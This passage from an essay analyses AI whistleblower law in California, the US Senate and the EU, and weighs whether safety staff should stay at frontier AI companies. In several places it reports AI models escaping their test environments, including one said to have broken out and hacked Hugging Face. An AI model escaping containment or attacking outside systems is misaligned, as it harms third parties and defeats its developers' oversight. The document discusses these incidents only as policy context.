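Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Early drafts again covered contractors, officers and board members. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between September 2 and 5 removed them and limited the new protection to employees in certain safety roles. Last-minute changes also removed protection for outside organisations that test models, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about bad publicity and about insiders revealing proprietary information.

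The law that emerged has two levels of protection. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, because it covers violations of any law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and it bars them from making materially false statements about such risks. So an employee who learns that the company has broken its published safety promises now has a legal violation to report.

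The second level is for covered employees, defined on FindLaw as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." They can report a danger that breaks no law if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

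These employees may report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press says they are protected only if someone has already been hurt or they predict a catastrophe, but that seems to be a misreading. Most of the "critical safety incidents" in the statute do involve actual harm, but the list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

A covered employee can report to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so a current employee who wants to testify to the Senate, as William Saunders did, should talk to a lawyer first. The law doesn't expressly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent. Developers can't use a non-disclosure agreement to block a protected report.

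Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with those a report accuses. LawAI doubts that the channel will keep employees anonymous, because a company that opens it only to covered employees will have a short list of suspects. An employee who comes under suspicion might also lack protection from retaliation, because using the channel requires only a good-faith belief that there is a danger, while protection requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard.

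As written, the remedies favour the employee. Under the text on FindLaw, an employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can intervene before the case ends, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider how the punishment might frighten other staff. But the civil penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, which is trivial to a company with over $500 million in revenue, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of damages and legal fees.

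A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

### Which companies does SB 53 reach?

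SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, and only OpenAI as a large developer.

That list is probably out of date. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests it expected the law to apply. A year later its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. "Most" suggests that at least one took more, which is enough for the law to cover the company. But the threshold looks badly chosen if a company can advance the frontier without crossing it. Staff at a new company that did so could rely only on section 1102.5.

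OpenAI is over the threshold, and the engineer in San Francisco, who runs cybersecurity tests, is probably a covered employee. A model that breaks out and hacks another company also fits two of the three kinds of incident. But nothing public suggests that the Hugging Face break-in hurt anyone or did anything like $1 billion of damage, so an engineer who predicted exactly what happened might have had no protection. They would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the model could do something much worse. They might do better to look in OpenAI's published framework for a promise about containment that the company was breaking.

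### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. It would protect reports about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. New York and Illinois laws that cover private employers use much the same words.

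The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force the dispute into arbitration first.

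The U.S. Senate text defines the reportable violation as a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues object that this requires the whistleblower to show both the danger and the inadequate response. An employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. Taken literally, the wording also seems to exclude the most useful warning, the engineer's first report to a manager that the model might break out, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond badly.

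It is also unclear whether double back pay includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If unvested shares are excluded, an engineer could win the case and still lose much of what they stood to earn. An engineer on a work visa could also lose the right to stay in the country, which the bill doesn't address.

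Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act include 22 advocacy groups that wrote to the relevant Senate committee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action on the bill since it went to that committee. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to the whistleblower bill. The Congressional Record (2026) says the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that it was available for a later vote, not that it had failed. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire.

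Federal legislation could also take protection away. A draft described in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) would override state laws on frontier AI safety, including California's, for three years. Without the safety duties in California's law, employees would have fewer violations to report, even if its whistleblower sections survived.

### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including breaches they reasonably suspect are very likely to happen. Since August 2, 2026, those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and also protects a whistleblower's relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks protecting relatives would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area,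 where spouses often both work in AI.

The directive also protects people who go to the press if they first reported to the authorities and saw no adequate action in time. They can go straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent danger, or that an official report would fail or bring retaliation. This protection is close to the fourth principle of the *Right to Warn* letter, which OpenAI refused.

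The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they can't find an expert audience at home. They should be careful, because the EU's whistleblower directive works through the employment laws of EU countries and would do little to restrain an employer in San Francisco. SB 53 also doesn't list foreign regulators among those a covered employee may tell.

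An engineer in Dublin would be better protected, but not fully. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that a leaky test environment didn't breach the Act. And a warning about the Hugging Face escape would have come before August 2, when whistleblower protection was extended to reports of AI Act breaches.

The table shows how the engineer's warning would fare under each law if they gave it today.

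| Law | Telling a manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if they reasonably believe the company is breaking a law | Same | No |
| California, SB 53 | If they are a covered employee and the danger could be catastrophic | Same, for the attorney general or a federal authority | No |
| New York | If they reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to the public | Same, usually after trying to tell the employer | No |
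| Federal bill, if enacted | Probably, though a first warning may not qualify | Yes, if the company has responded badly; also Congress | No |
| EU directive, for staff in the EU | If they reasonably suspect a breach of the AI Act | Same | Only if official reporting has failed or would fail, or the danger is imminent |

### Is narrow protection a mistake?

There is a reasonable case for protecting only a few people. LawAI acknowledges that those who manage serious risks are likely to be the best judges of them, so their reports should be better informed. A wrong report takes up the time of officials who don't yet have much expertise. Companies also have secrets worth keeping. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and get the rival's methods as well. Gandhi worried that the more people the law protects, the more of them will use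 it unfairly.

The need to protect secrets is a good reason to limit who hears a report, but a much weaker reason to limit who can make one. A contractor who writes in confidence to the attorney general gives nothing to a competitor, and trade-secret law would still apply if they did. The argument about expertise is better, but a job title is a crude measure of what someone knows. Companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, and those contractors may know more about a particular flaw than any employee does. SB 53 already requires reasonable cause, which should screen out most ill-informed reports.

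The high threshold for harm is even harder to defend. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, while New York's law covers significant danger to even one person. Few employees could estimate the death toll of a new kind of accident that precisely, and those who aren't sure the risk meets the threshold may say nothing.

### Proving retaliation

Even under a broader law, employees would still have to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for its chatbot and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, citing The Wall Street Journal, say the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her objections played no part and that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone.

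The law doesn't protect opposition to a product launch in itself, and adult content is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. To be protected, she would probably have to show that she had reported what she reasonably believed was a violation of some law, perhaps one that protects children. If she could, the timing would count in her favour, because another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Gitau and colleagues cite this presumption and want the federal bill to copy it.

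OpenAI could rebut that presumption by proving that it would have fired her anyway, and a genuine finding of discrimination would be a strong reason. An employee can be right about a product and also mistreat a colleague, and if the law ignored that, anyone who expected to be fired could protect themselves by filing a safety report first. But if the accusation was a pretext, the firing would have looked much the same from outside, and most of the evidence would be in the company's files. Her former colleagues can see that she objected and was gone within weeks, which may keep some of them quiet whatever the real reason was.

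## Whether to stay at the company or leave

An employee who has warned of a danger without result still has to decide whether to stay at the company. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded staff to leave, addressing the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He had endorsed the *Right to Warn* letter two years earlier. He said he wasn't judging people who stay and granted that they have real reasons to.

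The argument for leaving has three premises: the company is imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, the employee's work speeds this up or makes it look respectable, and the employee could do more good somewhere else. The first two are enough for someone who thinks it wrong to take part in such a project at all. Someone who judges by results also needs the third, and most of the debate among AI staff is about results.

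### Would somebody worse take over?

Some senior AI company employees accept much of the first premise. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) describes a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, but anyone who stops gives the lead to whoever is least worried about it.

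This objection has some force. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep developing AI, and the public would not have agreed to that either. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

But Bengio points out that each American company believes it must win because only it will use the technology morally. They can't all be right, so at best the argument works for staff at the most careful company and gives everyone else a reason to change employers. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation thread, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he called accepting the race a "hubristic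 gamble". He thought rushing to solve alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

Individual employees use a version of the same objection when they say that if they quit, the company will hire someone who cares less. In most technical jobs, being easy to replace weakens the case for staying as well as the case for leaving. If a company can replace an engineer within three months with somebody nearly as good, leaving barely slows the company, but staying barely improves it, so the engineer can hardly claim to be preventing a disaster by staying. The objection is much stronger for someone who decides whether an odd test result should delay a release, because a less worried replacement might approve a release that the first person would have stopped.

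### Does safety work on the inside help?

The second premise clearly applied to Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. It less obviously applies to people whose job is to make the models safe. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalists on LessWrong have argued about this for years.

An older forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues against taking safety jobs at AI companies. According to the post, safety researchers can't catch up with colleagues who keep making the models larger and connecting them to more things. It also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give other staff ideas for building those capabilities.

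One good example is InstructGPT, an early language model that Jan Leike's alignment team at OpenAI trained using people's ratings of its answers. The same approach made ChatGPT pleasant enough for ordinary people to use, and ChatGPT's success set off much of the present race. But the approach also taught models to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Whether the world is better off depends on how soon someone else would have developed the approach, which nobody knows.

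Joe Carlsmith took the other side in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. He thought, with some uncertainty, that this might be the most useful thing he could do, although he took the risk of catastrophe seriously and supported restraint on AI capabilities. The argument for working inside the company is about as strong as it can be for a job like his, because outsiders can criticise how Claude behaves but only Anthropic can train it to behave differently.

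This doesn't show that safety work in general makes up for the risk. Bengio thinks it isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. A safety researcher could check this against their own experience. If their findings have delayed a release or changed how the company trained a model, they have some evidence that their work does good. If their work has only made launches easier, they may mostly be making the company look respectable.

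Money makes it harder to judge honestly whether to stay. Carlsmith accepted equity, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable with that when he might one day have to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, and he acknowledged that the shares might still distort his incentives. The commenter seems right that refusing them would have been safer. Still, pay can't explain everyone's choice. Hubinger's former colleague Joe Benton says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was much money in language models.

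Bengio also admits to motivated reasoning. He writes that for years he told himself the dangers were remote, because he needed to believe that to continue the work he loved.

### Inside knowledge and outside work

The third premise depends on what the employee would do next. Bengio recommends groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting as well as advising, so his confidence in LawZero should count for less. But the funding weakens the old excuse that serious research can happen only at a frontier company.

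The best reason to stay is access to information and resources, and Bengio concedes that insiders have far more of both than the public. An employee's knowledge also becomes outdated after they leave. A researcher who quit in the spring may never have seen the model that causes trouble in the autumn.

But access is useful only to people who do something with it. Coxon told TIME, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Employees like that learn a great deal but pass none of it on to executives or outsiders. Anyone who stays for the sake of influence should raise objections even at some risk to themselves. They should also decide in advance what would make them quit, because otherwise each new model will seem only slightly worse than the last one they accepted.

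Activists outside the companies have less patience with these distinctions. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt training of the most powerful models until developers can make them safely. It uses only lobbying and lawful protest, and in June 2025 its supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police have arrested several of them. Guido Reichstadter, who had joined those blockades, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025 and called on its employees as well as its managers to stop.

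Anthropic carried on, and no employee appears to have resigned in response to either group. That November, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a report that a man once associated with Stop AI might intend to harm them. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, but staff who feel physically threatened are unlikely to discuss ethics with protesters. Other researchers, who knew Coxon as a colleague, replied publicly within a day.

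### What the resignations achieved

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 along with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. They had led a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but a team member told reporters that OpenAI often refused requests for a fraction of that. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would succeed safely. William Saunders, who had left that February, said "no comment" when asked why. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements were still in force, so Saunders's silence and Sutskever's praise are hard to interpret.

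OpenAI broke up the team, and before the end of the month it set up a new safety committee on its board. Leike may have helped bring about the committee, but he can't take all the credit, because Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the scandal over the agreements came to light in the same few days. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he evidently still believed in doing safety research at a company in the AI race, even though he had lost faith in OpenAI's priorities.

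Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026. His resignation letter, which was full of poetry, warned of a world "in peril", as Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. It drew about a million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post and more than 100 million for Coxon's.

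Coxon was 27 and junior to most of the people who had left before him. He revealed no specific misdeed, and readers who took him for a witness to a hidden scandal misunderstood him. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. These statements are compatible if he considered the race itself irresponsible.

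In the days after Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to pace their work. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day.

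The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that the call for a slowdown came after the resignation, but that order doesn't prove that the resignation caused it. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments that summer, and both companies had already paused some of their evaluations. Sanders had been pushing for a pause before Coxon wrote anything. Berkowitz also mentions the unpopularity of data centres and the midterm elections, then 51 days away, and suggests that the companies wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms set by someone else.

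Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, since public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was right, or that the next person to resign will get as much attention. An employee who is thinking of quitting to be heard should probably expect Sharma's million views, or far fewer.

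His colleagues' replies were unusual too. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

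Criticism of an employer is harder to dismiss when it comes from a current employee, who has a job to lose, than from a former one, who might be bitter and exaggerate. Outsiders may also find such criticism appalling. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, found the replies more shocking than the resignation and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing a danger he is trying to reduce. But he owes the public an explanation of why a company with no plan should keep going, and "Anthropic is trying its best" is a weak one.

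Joe Benton chose a middle course between staying and leaving. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. (Lichtenberg mistakenly lists him among Anthropic's staff at the time of the resignation.) *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton wants companies to report near misses and accept independent checks on their safety standards. This is a good answer to the problem of access, as long as the companies let evaluators in. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in before he arrived, and it is too early to say what his move has changed.

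### Protesting together

A company can easily replace one employee who quits, but not several hundred. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

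This is the clearest success of collective dissent at an AI company, but it was partial. The Pentagon found other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Later protests at Google achieved less. In 2021 more than 90 workers at Google and over 300 at Amazon signed an anonymous letter against Project Nimbus, the companies' cloud contract with the Israeli government. The contract continued, and Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over it in April 2024. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking it to end its dealings with military organisations. In August TIME reported that they had received no meaningful reply. By 2024 Google had shown that it would fire protesters. It probably had more reason to concede in 2018, when Maven was a small contract and a much larger share of the staff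 seemed ready to make trouble.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had many more signers than the DeepMind one. Lichtenberg counts over 1,100, and Nolan over 1,300. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the automated development of AI. The request made sense because, as Benton notes, companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could be breaking antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the letter alongside that month's news of escaped models.

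But the signers sacrificed little. Executives signed the letter, nobody promised to stop work, and the companies kept building more powerful models. Six weeks later, the companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace. The letter may have made that easier, but other events that summer also contributed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their talk was just a bid for regulation that suited them. Their employees could reasonably challenge them in the same way.

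Employees have more power than they have used. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision within days by threatening to leave together. There appears to be no comparable pledge on safety. Several hundred researchers could, for example, promise to quit if their company trains a much stronger model before outsiders have checked its safeguards. This would largely answer the worry that people who quit will just be replaced, and nobody would have to give up their shares unless the company trained the model anyway.

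### Rotblat and Szilard

People in AI often compare themselves to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined it because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left Los Alamos. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they thought the bomb would save lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

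Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in 1944 didn't delay the bomb, and it couldn't persuade his colleagues because he had agreed not to tell them his reasons. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which he helped to found and with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Someone who leaves an AI company quietly can also expect to have little or no immediate effect.

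Leo Szilard did as much as anyone to start the American atomic bomb project, and he stayed on at its Chicago laboratory. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Allies had published their surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed passing it on, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard had the inside position that people stay for, but his petition still had to go through the men he disagreed with. After the war he helped defeat a bill that would have left the army with a large say over atomic energy, and his part in the project surely helped him get a hearing.

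The comparison has limits. The physicists were building a weapon for a government at war and knew it would kill people if it worked, whereas AI researchers mostly hope to build something useful and disagree about whether it will kill anyone. AI researchers can also write to the public, which Szilard could not do without breaking wartime secrecy.

Rotblat's example is still useful because his reason for taking part could turn out to be false, and he left when it did. Many AI staff say they stay because their rivals won't stop. In September 2026 the heads of four of those rivals said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible. China might still not slow down, and the four might not have meant what they said. But an employee who stayed because of the race between American companies now has a weaker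 reason to stay, and should notice if they have started looking for a new one.
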